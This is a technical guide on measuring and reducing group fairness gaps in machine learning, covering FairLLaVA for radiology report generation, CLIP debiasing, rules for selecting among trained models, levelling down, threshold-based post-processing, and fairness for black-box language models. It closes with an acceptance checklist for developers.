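Song and colleagues also concluded that the best reward models are fairer, because the two highest-ranked models had the smallest gaps relative to their average score (10% and 12%, compared with up to 263% for the others). That comparison is unreliable because the training loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave the model equally good but shrink the relative gap. By the significance test, the top-ranked model had the second-strongest differences between fields.

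Such gaps in scores don't necessarily harm anyone, because the chat model learns by comparing possible answers to the same prompt. If a reward model takes one point off every economics answer, the best answer to each economics question still scores highest, and the training result doesn't change. Economists would get worse answers if the reward model were worse at telling good economics answers from bad ones. To measure that, researchers would need pairs of answers in each field with known preferences, to compare how often the reward model picks the better one.

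## Fine-tuning vision-language models that write free text

A vision-language model takes an image and text and writes an answer. For example, it can draft a radiologist's report from a chest X-ray. Recall and the other rates used so far need a fixed list of classes, which a report doesn't have. Two correct reports may share few words, and a report can fail by omitting a finding, such as an enlarged heart.

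For models that write radiology reports, researchers define fairness as equal quality across patient groups. Tests of bias in language models often check word associations, such as whether a model links "nurse" with women. These tests don't help here because radiology reports rarely mention the patient's sex or race.

### Measuring the quality gap

The usual procedure scores each generated report against the radiologist's own and averages the scores within each group. If $M_a$ is the average for group $a$, the gap is the distance between the best-served and worst-served groups:

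$$\Delta M = \max_a M_a - \min_a M_a$$

The result depends on which score is used. BLEU and ROUGE count overlapping words and phrases. RadGraph-F1 extracts findings, body parts and the links between them, then compares them. GREEN uses a language model to look for clinically significant errors.

A model can have higher ROUGE scores for one group and higher clinical accuracy for another. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in AI-Based Medical Text Generation*, trained models on MIMIC-CXR, a public set of chest X-rays and reports from one US hospital. The models' ROUGE scores were higher for Black and younger patients, but their accuracy on 14 chest conditions was mostly higher for White and older patients. ROUGE scores also tend to be lower when the radiologist's report is longer. The clinical scores are therefore the better guide, since a ROUGE gap may partly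 reflect how much radiologists write about each group.

A small gap can also mean that the model is equally bad for everyone. Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *FairLLaVA*, therefore divide the overall score by one plus the gap, which gives the equity-scaled score:

$$ES = \frac{M_{\text{all}}}{1 + \Delta M}$$

FairLLaVA is a fine-tuning method, and LLaVA-Rad is an existing radiology model trained without a fairness term. The table compares their gaps in RadGraph-F1 between women and men.

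| Model | Overall score | Gap | Equity-scaled, 0–100 scale | Equity-scaled, 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 29.80 | 2.23 | 9.2 | 0.292 |
| FairLLaVA | 28.52 | 0.47 | 19.4 | 0.284 |

On the 0–100 scale, FairLLaVA scores twice as high as LLaVA-Rad. On the 0–1 scale, the gaps become 0.0223 for LLaVA-Rad and 0.0047 for FairLLaVA, and LLaVA-Rad scores higher, although the reports are the same. The ranking changes because the formula adds 1 to the gap, so a one-point gap halves the score on the 0–100 scale but lowers it by only 1% on the 0–1 scale, where it is 0.01. On the 0–100 scale, a model with FairLLaVA's gap would tie with LLaVA-Rad even if its overall score were only 13.6.

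Bhosale and colleagues report their main results on the 0–100 scale. Other papers use the 0–1 scale, and some add up every group's distance from the overall score instead of taking the largest gap. Equity-scaled scores from different papers are therefore not comparable, and the overall score and raw gap are more informative.

### How FairLLaVA works

FairLLaVA combines Vicuna-7B, a language model from 2023 with seven billion parameters, with an image encoder pretrained on biomedical images. A small network called the projector translates the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. The first stage of training adjusts only the projector, using the ordinary loss for predicting the next word of the report. The second stage adds the fairness term and repeats these steps for each batch:

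1. The model processes the X-rays. FairLLaVA takes the hidden states, the numbers the language model computes internally, from a middle layer and condenses them into one list $h_i$ for each patient.
2. A small classifier $\phi$ for each attribute learns to predict the patient's age band, sex or race from that list. This step changes only the classifiers.
3. With the classifiers frozen, FairLLaVA estimates the mutual information between the hidden states and the groups.
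4. It updates the projector and a set of low-rank adapters to reduce both that estimate and the ordinary loss. The language model's original weights and the image encoder stay frozen.

For a batch of $B$ patients, where $a_i$ is patient $i$'s group, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_i \ln \phi(a_i \mid h_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ne i} \ln \phi(a_i \mid h_j)$$

The first part measures how well the classifier recognises each patient's group from that patient's own hidden state. The second measures how well it does so from other patients' hidden states. In a batch of two women and two men, if the classifier gives each patient's true sex a probability of 0.9, the first part is −0.11, the second is −1.57, and the estimate is their difference, 1.46. If the hidden states contained no information about sex, the classifier would give 0.5 every time and the estimate would be zero.

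The classifiers have only about 57,000 parameters in total. The finished model is attribute-blind, since only training uses the group labels.

Bhosale and colleagues got a higher overall RadGraph-F1 when they trained the age classifier jointly with the model (28.5) than when they trained it first and then froze it (27.2). They think a strong, fixed classifier pushes the model to discard clinical information along with the signs of age.

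### Several attributes and their combinations

For several attributes, FairLLaVA takes a weighted sum of the separate estimates. This sum doesn't cover intersectional groups. Suppose the four combinations of sex and age are equally common, and the hidden state reveals only whether a patient is "an older woman or a younger man". The classifiers can't use this to predict sex or age better than chance, so both estimates are zero. Yet it narrows the four combinations down to two, and the model could still write worse reports for those two.

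A single classifier for every combination of age, sex and race would close this loophole, but three age bands, two sexes and five racial categories make 30 combinations, and some would probably contain very few reports. In one breakdown of 2,000 test reports, only 87 came from patients under 45 and only 51 from Hispanic patients.

Bhosale and colleagues also measured the gap for each attribute among patients who matched on the other two, such as the age gap among patients of the same race and sex. Relative to LLaVA-Rad, the RadGraph-F1 gap fell from 10.4 to 7.3 points for age, but only from 3.6 to 3.3 for race and from 1.2 to 1.1 for sex. These comparisons vary one attribute at a time, so they don't measure the gap between the best-served and worst-served combinations of age, race and sex.

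### Results on X-rays and skin lesions

On MIMIC-CXR, Bhosale and colleagues compared FairLLaVA with LLaVA-Rad and with three fairness methods built on the same language model and image encoder. The three methods were resampling by group size, reweighting by group size, and adversarial training with a pretrained classifier. All figures are on a 0–100 scale.

| Training | RadGraph-F1, overall | Race gap | Age gap | Sex gap | GREEN, overall | Race gap | Age gap | Sex gap |
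|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 29.8 | 6.2 | 20.0 | 2.2 | 35.8 | 8.0 | 16.9 | 2.3 |
| Resampling | 25.6 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 0.6 | 34.6 | 15.3 | 16.1 | 1.2 |
| Reweighting | 20.8 | 5.3 | 8.6 | 1.1 | 24.4 | 5.5 | 14.9 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 10.6 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 3.0 | 11.3 | 0.3 |
| FairLLaVA | 28.5 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 0.5 | 34.3 | 10.0 | 12.3 | 1.8 |

FairLLaVA has the best balance of fairness and overall score in the table. It narrowed all three RadGraph-F1 gaps substantially and lost only 1.3 points of overall score, but its race gap on GREEN widened from 8.0 to 10.0 points. Reweighting left smaller GREEN gaps for race and sex but lowered the overall score by a third, and resampling nearly doubled the race gap.

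In the published results, FairLLaVA had the best equity-scaled score in 7 of 12 comparisons. If the gaps were measured on the 0–1 scale, LLaVA-Rad would overtake it on RadGraph-F1 for race and sex, but not for age. Bhosale and colleagues warn that the confidence intervals are wide, partly because the smallest groups contain few patients.

FairLLaVA's results were weaker on PadChest, a Spanish collection of X-rays. The GREEN gap between age groups was 31.5 points with LLaVA-Rad and 30.5 with FairLLaVA, compared with 32.9 for resampling and 33.5 for reweighting. FairLLaVA's overall scores were slightly higher than LLaVA-Rad's, but the age gap remained large.

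The third test used HAM10000, a set of 10,015 skin lesion images with seven possible diagnoses. The models answered in free text, and Bhosale and colleagues extracted the diagnosis from each answer to compute accuracy.

| Training | Equity-scaled accuracy, sex | Equity-scaled accuracy, age |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 14.1 | 2.0 |
| Resampling | 11.8 | 2.2 |
| Reweighting | 11.5 | 1.7 |
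| FairLLaVA | 19.6 | 2.6 |

Without the raw accuracies, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from smaller gaps. If accuracy were 80% for both models, the age scores would imply a gap of about 29 points with FairLLaVA and 39 with ordinary fine-tuning. Some of the gap in each model may arise because the common diagnoses differ with age. Comparing recall between groups for each of the seven known diagnoses would separate this effect from unequal performance on the same diagnosis.

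### Why balancing the counts was not enough

Bhosale and colleagues found that report quality didn't match group size, contrary to the assumption behind resampling and reweighting that a model serves a group badly because it has seen few examples of it. White patients are the largest racial group in MIMIC-CXR, but no baseline model wrote its best reports for them. Black patients nearly always got the best reports, with less than half as many examples as white patients. In PadChest, patients over 65 are the largest age group but never got the best reports. Bhosale and colleagues attribute the gaps partly to signs of race, age and sex in the images, and to differences in equipment and in how common each disease is.

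Chen and colleagues also oversampled male cases to match the number of female ones, and the gap remained. This is weak evidence against oversampling, because their data had 50,273 male and 51,965 female cases, so balancing added only about 3% more male cases.

Their own method ignores group sizes and, in each batch, updates the model only on the cases with the highest loss. The loss includes a term for ranking candidate reports by quality, which emphasizes errors about disease. The method cut the gaps by 35% on average, and overall quality typically changed by less than 2%. It also removed most of the significant differences between combinations of sex, race and age, without using those labels in training.

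### Weights and penalties with low-rank adapters

In *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested simpler methods on Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with about eight billion parameters. They trained low-rank adapters on 7,000 eye images to answer whether a patient has glaucoma, then compared accuracy across Hispanic patients, non-Hispanic patients and patients of unknown ethnicity.

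Weighting the groups by the inverse of their size cut the largest accuracy gap between them from 3.80 points to 1.17. But the percentages are consistent with a test set of only 76 Hispanic patients, of whom the ordinary model diagnosed 43 correctly and the weighted model 41. Accuracy was highest for Hispanic patients, so those two extra errors account for the whole improvement. The gap narrowed through levelling down, and the difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. Overall accuracy was about 53% on a yes-or-no question, so neither model had learned much about glaucoma.

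A penalty on the difference in average probability gave erratic results. The gap was 2.1 points at a strength of 0.1, 6.0 at 0.5 and 2.0 at 1. Each figure comes from a single training run, so they are weak evidence of which strength is best.

### Models that match images to text

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, turns an image and a sentence into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. It doesn't write text. A developer can use it to classify an eye scan by comparing the scan with sentences such as "a photo of glaucoma" and "a photo of non-glaucoma" and picking the closer one.

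FairCLIP, a 2024 method, fine-tunes CLIP with a penalty based on the similarity between each scan and the same patient's clinical notes. In each batch, it penalises the distance between each group's distribution of similarities and the distribution for the whole batch. The distance is an approximate form of the optimal transport measure used in the Wasserstein penalty for text classifiers.

Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, reran FairCLIP's experiments and couldn't confirm that it improves fairness or accuracy. They found that the original code differed from the published formula and used the test set to select the final model. The penalty did reduce the distance it targets, which for Black patients fell from about 12,000 with ordinary fine-tuning to 31. But the AUC fell from 70.1 to 66.3, and the demographic parity gap between racial groups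 rose from 8.8 points to 11.8, with large variation between runs.

The likely reason is that the penalty equalises how well scans match their patients' notes, but the diagnosis depends on how scans compare with two fixed sentences. Bakker and colleagues also extended the penalty to several attributes, using a weighted sum like FairLLaVA's. On face photos with seven racial and nine age groups, the AUC for predicting sex was about 98 with or without the penalty, and for children under three it stayed near 88.

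Other methods for CLIP have also had modest effects. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tested two of them, FairerCLIP and SFID, on recognising wavy hair in celebrity photos. The accuracy gap between women and men was 16.0 points with plain CLIP, 15.6 with FairerCLIP and 13.7 with SFID. SFID also lowered accuracy by 2 points. An ordinary image classifier trained for the task had a gap of 6.8 points and was 12 points more accurate than CLIP.

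*A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) compares four earlier methods on a smaller version of CLIP. On FACET, a collection of photos of people, the methods lowered the worst recall gap between the sexes from 48.9 points to between 46.6 and 47.6, but they also lowered the F1 score by 8 to 10 points.

Larger models that write text don't reliably have smaller gaps either. Tan and colleagues tested several model families on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions about photos. Averaged over the data sets, the accuracy gap for Google's Gemma 3 was 10.5 points with 4 billion parameters, 2.1 with 12 billion and 3.2 with 27 billion. For Meta's Llama 3.2, it was 10.1 points with 11 billion and 11.1 with 90 billion. Switching families changed the gaps more than choosing a larger model did.

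### When the group matters for the diagnosis

FairLLaVA tries to remove information about age, sex and race from the hidden states, but doctors use this information. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues argue in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) that removing group information is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness.

If hidden states are identically distributed in two groups, so are the predictions. Removing all group information therefore imposes demographic parity, which conflicts with accurate diagnosis when disease rates differ. The conflict is worse for reports because they cover many findings. Petersen and colleagues simulated groups with different disease rates and found that the correct labels alone predict a patient's group more reliably as the number of labels grows. An accurate report therefore has to contain some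 information about the group.

The problem remains even if a disease is equally common in both groups. Suppose patients in one group usually see a doctor later, when they are sicker. To make the hidden states match, the model has to represent a moderately ill patient from one group the same way as a severely ill patient from the other, and it will then predict the same risk for both.

The experiments suggest that the harm depends on how forcefully the training removes the information. The adversarial method cut the GREEN score to about a quarter of LLaVA-Rad's, which Bhosale and colleagues attribute to the model forgetting clinical knowledge. FairLLaVA had a smaller loss on MIMIC-CXR and a slight gain on PadChest. But an average over all findings could hide errors on a rare disease that mostly affects one group.

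Bhosale and colleagues tried to test this by comparing how often each finding appears in the real and generated reports for each group. The two rates were mostly within 6 percentage points of each other. However, they kept only findings with a rate of at least 70% in a group, which excludes every rare disease. The rates also look too high to be diagnoses, since they would mean that 74% of patients under 45 had a pneumothorax (collapsed lung). The counts probably include phrases such as "no pneumothorax", in which case they reflect which conditions the reports mention rather than which ones the model detects.

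Training for clinical accuracy may narrow gaps between groups even without a fairness term. In *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than 560,000 X-ray studies from over 80 institutions. They rewarded it for reports that scored well on several measures, including clinical errors, and used no fairness term. On a separate test set, the scores for different sexes, ages and races overlapped, and every group's scores were higher than with the next-best model. Overlapping scores can still hide moderate gaps, and Liu and colleagues didn't compare their method with fairness training, but their result gives developers a reason to try a better report model before adding a fairness penalty.

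## Comparing trained models, and adjusting outputs instead of retraining

Trying several penalty strengths, learning rates and random seeds leaves a developer with dozens of trained models, and the most accurate one is rarely the fairest. Developers usually set a minimum accuracy and choose the model with the smallest fairness gap among those that meet it, so the choice can depend on where that minimum is set.

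### Two selection rules

To compare FairGrad with other methods, Maheshwari and Perrot trained every combination of settings for 50 epochs and kept the model from each of the last five epochs. For each method, they took the models whose validation accuracy was within 0.03 of that method's highest and chose the one with the smallest validation gap. To test FairDRO, Jung and colleagues took the models that kept at least 95% of the accuracy of ordinary training and chose the one with the smallest classwise accuracy gap.

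Suppose that ordinary training reaches 80% accuracy and that a fairness method produces these four models:

| Model | Validation accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0% | 0.18 |
| 2 | 79.5% | 0.12 |
| 3 | 76.5% | 0.07 |
| 4 | 71.0% | 0.03 |

The method's best accuracy is 82%, so the FairGrad rule sets the floor at 79% and selects model 2. The FairDRO rule sets it at 76% (95% of 80%) and selects model 3. The FairDRO rule can also be the stricter one. If another method never got above 74%, the FairGrad rule would accept a model with 71% accuracy, while the FairDRO rule would reject all of that method's models. A developer who has to justify the accuracy lost to fairness training needs a floor based on the accuracy of ordinary training.

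Either rule can select a useless model if accuracy counts every example equally. Suppose 96% of examples belong to one class and ordinary training reaches 97% accuracy. A model that always predicts that class has no gap between groups and meets both accuracy floors. Jung and colleagues avoid this by weighting every cell equally when they compute accuracy, so with two classes such a model scores 50%. They acknowledge that this measure can understate a loss of accuracy in the largest groups.

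Choosing the model with the smallest measured gap also favours models whose gaps were underestimated by chance. If 50 models all had a true gap of 0.10, and each measurement had an independent standard error of 0.02, the smallest measured gap would be about 0.055 on average. The developer should therefore measure the chosen model's gap again on test data that was not used to choose it.

### What a report on the chosen model needs

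A result from one random seed is weak evidence of how well a method works. On the toxic comments about five ethnic groups, Agarwal and colleagues' reduction had an average gap of 9.5 points over four runs, with a standard deviation of 6.2. A single run could have put it ahead of every other method or behind ordinary training. Maheshwari and Perrot used five runs and split the data afresh for each one, so the spread in their results also reflects which people were in the test set.

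Reporting a single selected model also leaves out the rest of the accuracy-fairness frontier, which is the best accuracy reachable at each size of gap. On the UTKFace photos, distillation was more accurate than FairDRO but left a larger gap, so a reader needs a plot of all the candidates to choose. Jung and colleagues draw straight lines between models in their plots, but a point on such a line represents a random mixture of two models, which a developer may not be willing to deploy.

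The report should also give recall and the number of people in every cell, and the largest gap as well as the mean. *CIFA* (2026), an audit of face classifiers, reports the worst group's accuracy and its gap from overall accuracy. On UTKFace, with the image network ResNet-50, a group-weighted loss raised the worst group's accuracy from 65.9% to 74.2%, while group DRO narrowed the gap most, from 26.4 points to 16.7. On celebrity photos, the group-weighted loss did best on both measures with ResNet-50, but weighted sampling did best with ViT-B/16, a different network design. Because the best method varied with the dataset and network, a developer's own comparison is a better guide than a ranking from someone else's experiment.

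### Levelling down

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a method can equalise recall by raising it for the worse-served group or by lowering it for the better-served one (levelling down). The solution that loses the least accuracy usually does both.

Jung and colleagues' results on two tabular tasks show how much the choice of measure matters. Gaps are in points.

| Training | Adult: gap | Adult: worst-cell accuracy | COMPAS: gap | COMPAS: worst-cell accuracy |
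|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.8 | 76.9% | 14.5 | 50.8% |
| Group DRO over all cells | 6.2 | 78.6% | 6.7 | 57.6% |
| FairDRO | 2.0 | 75.6% | 5.2 | 53.9% |

For both tasks, FairDRO is the best choice if only the gaps matter, but group DRO is if the goal is better predictions for the worst-served people.

To spot levelling down, the developer compares each cell's recall with the ordinary model's. *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (2026) reduces this comparison to one number. It ranks the groups from worst to best under the ordinary model, then calculates the share that improve before the first that doesn't. If the two worst of four groups improve and the third doesn't, the score is 2/4. A score of zero means the worst-served group did not improve.

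Changes in threshold can distort this check. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), a post-processing method lowered accuracy for the worst intersectional group by 13.3 points, but lowered balanced accuracy, which counts both classes equally, by only 3.2 points. The method had moved the decision thresholds, which reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and plain accuracy mostly counts errors on the more common class. Balanced accuracy gives the more cautious estimate of the harm.

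Levelling down also happens outside experiments. Under a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers ads for opportunities such as housing, so that the audience for each ad would differ less from the people eligible to see it. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the new system reduced the differences that the settlement measures. It also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads, a loss that the settlement's measures do not limit.

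One of three common responses to the problem is a tolerance band, as Maheshwari and Perrot suggest. The developer or the law may set its width. Under the 80% rule in the US, for example, the lowest group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. A tolerance band removes the pressure to close the last few points of the gap, which are often the most harmful to close, but a model can still get inside the band by serving one group worse.

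A minimum-performance target is stricter. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines an equality rule with a baseline that each group must reach, which rules out achieving equality by harming the better-off group. In class 3 of the running example, the three groups' recalls were 0.80, 0.70 and 0.50. If every group must reach 0.65, a model with a recall of 0.50 for all three fails, while one with recalls of 0.80, 0.72 and 0.66 passes despite a gap of 0.14.

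Tan and colleagues use a no-harm criterion, under which no group's risk may exceed its risk under the ordinary model. This is the most direct protection, but it is hard to verify for small cells. With 280 cells, many would show a small drop in performance by chance even if the new model were as good as the ordinary one, so the developer has to judge each drop against its standard error.

### Whether retraining was necessary

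A comparison of fairness methods should include a model that was not trained for fairness. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 11,000 models to compare fairness methods with the simplest alternative, which is to take the most accurate model available and set a separate threshold for each group. They argue that two mistakes had made this alternative look worse than it is.

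The first mistake is to compare methods that allow different gaps in error rates between groups. Researchers usually set the thresholds to make error rates exactly equal, while the competing training methods left some gap and so kept more accuracy. Cruz and Hardt wrote a procedure that finds the best thresholds for any allowed gap.

The other mistake is to compare methods built on different underlying models. Suppose an ordinary model has 82% accuracy, and adjusting its thresholds to reach a gap of 0.05 lowers that to 79%. A fairness-trained model reaches 80% at the same gap, so fairness training seems better. Cruz and Hardt check this by "unprocessing" the fairness-trained model, which means resetting its thresholds for accuracy alone. If it then reaches 83%, its scores were already better than the ordinary model's, perhaps because its developers searched more settings. The proper comparison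 is between the fairness-trained model and this 83% model with its thresholds adjusted to the same gap.

The test used tabular data about income, jobs, health insurance and similar outcomes, mostly with four racial groups. For each task, the researchers trained 1,000 models, picked the one with the highest unprocessed accuracy regardless of fairness, and adjusted its thresholds to meet each fairness tolerance. On test data, the adjusted versions of that one model matched or beat all 1,000 models at every size of fairness gap. Agarwal and colleagues' reduction, one of the strongest training methods, took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model it was built on.

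The result has a theoretical basis. Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that adjusting a nearly perfect probability estimate is nearly optimal under equalized odds, and models trained on large tabular datasets may produce such estimates. Cruz and Hardt didn't test images or text, where large networks can be badly overconfident. All their tasks had two classes, and their adjusted models use the sensitive attribute to make predictions.

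### Adjusting outputs when there are many classes

With many classes there is no single threshold to move. *A Reduction to Binary Approach for Debiasing Multiclass Datasets* (Alabdulmohsin, Schrouff and Koyejo, 2022) shows how correcting each class separately can fail. In its example, two people belong to one group and a third person to another, and the aim is for the groups to have the same average probabilities. Each entry lists the probabilities of three classes.

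| Step | Person 1 | Person 2 | Average of persons 1 and 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Each class corrected alone | 1, 0.50, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.50 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.33, 0.17, 0.50 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.40 |
| Projection | 0.68, 0.32, 0 | 0.23, 0, 0.77 | 0.45, 0.16, 0.38 | 0.45, 0.16, 0.38 |

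Correcting each class alone makes the averages match, but the numbers for persons 1 and 3 no longer add up to 1. Rescaling them brings back a gap of up to 0.10. The last row is a projection, which is the set of valid probabilities closest to the original, here in squared distance, that satisfies the fairness rule. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues compute it by alternating between correcting the classes and restoring the totals, which takes 50 to 100 rounds. They apply it to the training labels, so the trained model doesn't need group membership as an input. FairProjection, a 2022 method, applies the same idea to a trained model's outputs. In most of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' experiments, correcting each class alone and rescaling did about as well as projection, so it is a reasonable first attempt as long as the developer measures the gap afterwards.

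A developer can also multiply the class probabilities by a factor for each class and group, then predict the class with the highest result. For equal recall, the formula that Zhang and colleagues derive for OptFair gives the score for class $k$ and a person in group $a$ as

$$s_k = \eta_k \left(1 + \frac{\lambda_{k,a}}{P(Y=k, A=a)} - \frac{\sum_{a'}\lambda_{k,a'}}{P(Y=k)}\right)$$

where $\eta_k$ is the probability of class $k$ and the $\lambda$s are the multipliers. In the running example, group C's class 3 members make up 2% of the data and class 3 makes up 22%. If the only nonzero multiplier is 0.01, for group C in class 3, the factor for class 3 is 1.45 for members of group C and 0.95 for everyone else. A member of group C with probabilities of 0.26, 0.38 and 0.36 now scores 0.52 for class 3, so the prediction changes from class 2 to class 3. A member of group A with the same probabilities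 stays in class 2.

Group C members who truly belong to class 2 can have those probabilities too, and the adjustment misclassifies them. The procedure therefore has to fit the multipliers for all nine cells together. Zhang and colleagues show that this is a convex problem, so gradient steps reach the best solution without retraining the network. The adjustment can only work if the probabilities contain useful uncertainty. If the network assigns class 3 a probability of 0.005 for someone who belongs there, multiplying it by 1.45 does not change the prediction.

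### When the group is unknown at the time of use

The attribute-blind version of OptFair trains a second model to estimate each person's group from the same input, then averages the factor over the groups, weighted by those estimates. If the person above has an estimated 60% probability of being in group C, assuming class 3 is the true class, the factor is 1.25 and the score for class 3 is 0.45, which changes the prediction from class 2 to class 3. If the probability is 10%, the score is 0.36 and the prediction remains class 2.

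According to Zhang and colleagues' error bound, mistakes in either model can widen the gap beyond the tolerance. In their experiments, the method generally balanced accuracy and fairness better than three other attribute-blind ways of adjusting outputs, including FairProjection. Its lead was clearer among training methods than among output adjustments.

### Combining training with post-processing

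Zhang and colleagues tested whether combining fairness-aware training with output adjustment works better than using either alone. They trained with OptFair until the gap fell below a preset level, then adjusted the outputs. On the exam and income tasks, the only two they tried, this occasionally gave small gains, but the results usually fell between those of the two methods used separately. Combining them can still be useful because it can let developers choose the trade-off after training. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) does this with a single trained network, but so far only for two classes and two groups.

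A wider test gave less encouraging results. Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026), in *FairSelect*, built a toolkit with twelve fairness methods that act on the data, the training or the outputs. On synthetic data, where they had planted the kinds of bias that the methods were designed to fix, combinations narrowed the equalized odds gap by an average of 3.3 points, against 1.8 for single methods. They then predicted two-year stroke risk for patients with an irregular heartbeat, using seven types of model and groups defined by race and sex:

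| Change from ordinary training | One method | Several methods |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that narrowed the equalized odds gap | 22.3% | 26.2% |
| Runs that narrowed the demographic parity gap | 27.4% | 26.2% |
| Average change in the equalized odds gap | +7.2 points | +16.3 points |
| Average change in AUC | −0.011 | −0.048 |

About three quarters of the runs didn't narrow the gap, and combinations did more damage on average. Some combinations worked well, though. Reweighting the data and then training an ensemble on balanced samples cut a random forest's equalized odds gap from 6.3 points to 1.4 and lowered its AUC only from 0.824 to 0.813. But Souligne and colleagues picked this example from many runs, so part of the improvement may be luck. Some cells may also have been tiny, since the ordinary decision tree had a gap of 100 points, the largest possible. Their results are a good reason to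 test each method separately before adding another.

### Language models that can only be queried

Companies such as OpenAI let developers send prompts to their largest models but don't release the weights, so developers can't change the models' loss. Asking for fair answers in the prompt gives unreliable results. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) instead uses the language model to produce a few informative numbers and trains a small fair classifier on them.

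1. Write multiple-choice prompts that ask for the class and the group. For equalized odds, one prompt asks for the class, and one more for each class asks for the group on the assumption that the class is correct. For example, "Given the income is >$50k, what is the race?"
2. Collect the probability the model gives each answer, and combine them into one number for every pair of class and group.
3. Correct these numbers with logistic regression on labelled examples, because raw probabilities depend heavily on the wording of the prompt.
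4. Train a fair classifier on the corrected numbers, or adjust them directly with a post-processing method.

With 28 classes, the first step would need 29 prompts per person. When the text makes the group obvious, as in the biographies, Xian and colleagues ask about the occupation and the sex separately, so two prompts are enough. OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most likely answers, so they gave any occupation not among them a very low score.

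They tested GPT-4o and three models with public weights on five data sets. Two of these were text data sets, the biographies with 28 occupations and a set of comments that mention any of five religions, where one comment can belong to several groups. The method worked with all four models and generally did better with the more capable ones. With the public models, it also gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than classifiers trained on the models' internal features.

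The method's advantage comes from needing little data. On the Adult income task, it reduces each person to four numbers, compared with 4,096 for the smallest model's internal features. With fewer than 1,000 training examples, the four numbers gave the best results. With more data, classifiers trained on the original table did better, and the internal features eventually gave the best results of all.

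Asking the model about the group usually helped. It made no difference on the reoffending data, where the model predicted race poorly (66% balanced accuracy), or on the biographies, where the probabilities of the 28 occupations already predicted sex with 88% balanced accuracy. The biographies also show why a report needs to include the largest gap. Xian and colleagues' most accurate classifier had a demographic parity gap of 9 points but an equalized odds gap of 49.

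The method depends on how much information the model's answers contain about the class and the group, and it does not improve those answers. It also requires a company's model to predict people's race or sex, which some organisations will not allow. If an interface does not return probabilities, the developer has to estimate them by asking the same question many times.

### An acceptance checklist

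Before accepting a model, the developer should be able to answer yes to these questions:

- Did the team write down the fairness rule, the accuracy floor and the tolerance before comparing models?
- Does the report give recall and the number of people for every cell, along with the largest gap and its uncertainty?
- Do the results hold over at least four or five random seeds, on test data that nobody used for choosing the model?
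- Does every cell with enough people reach its minimum recall, without a clear drop from ordinary training?
- Did the team plot the whole frontier, including an ordinary model with adjusted outputs?
- If the model combines several methods, does it beat each of them used alone?
- Will the system have the group information it needs when it is in use, and may it lawfully use it?
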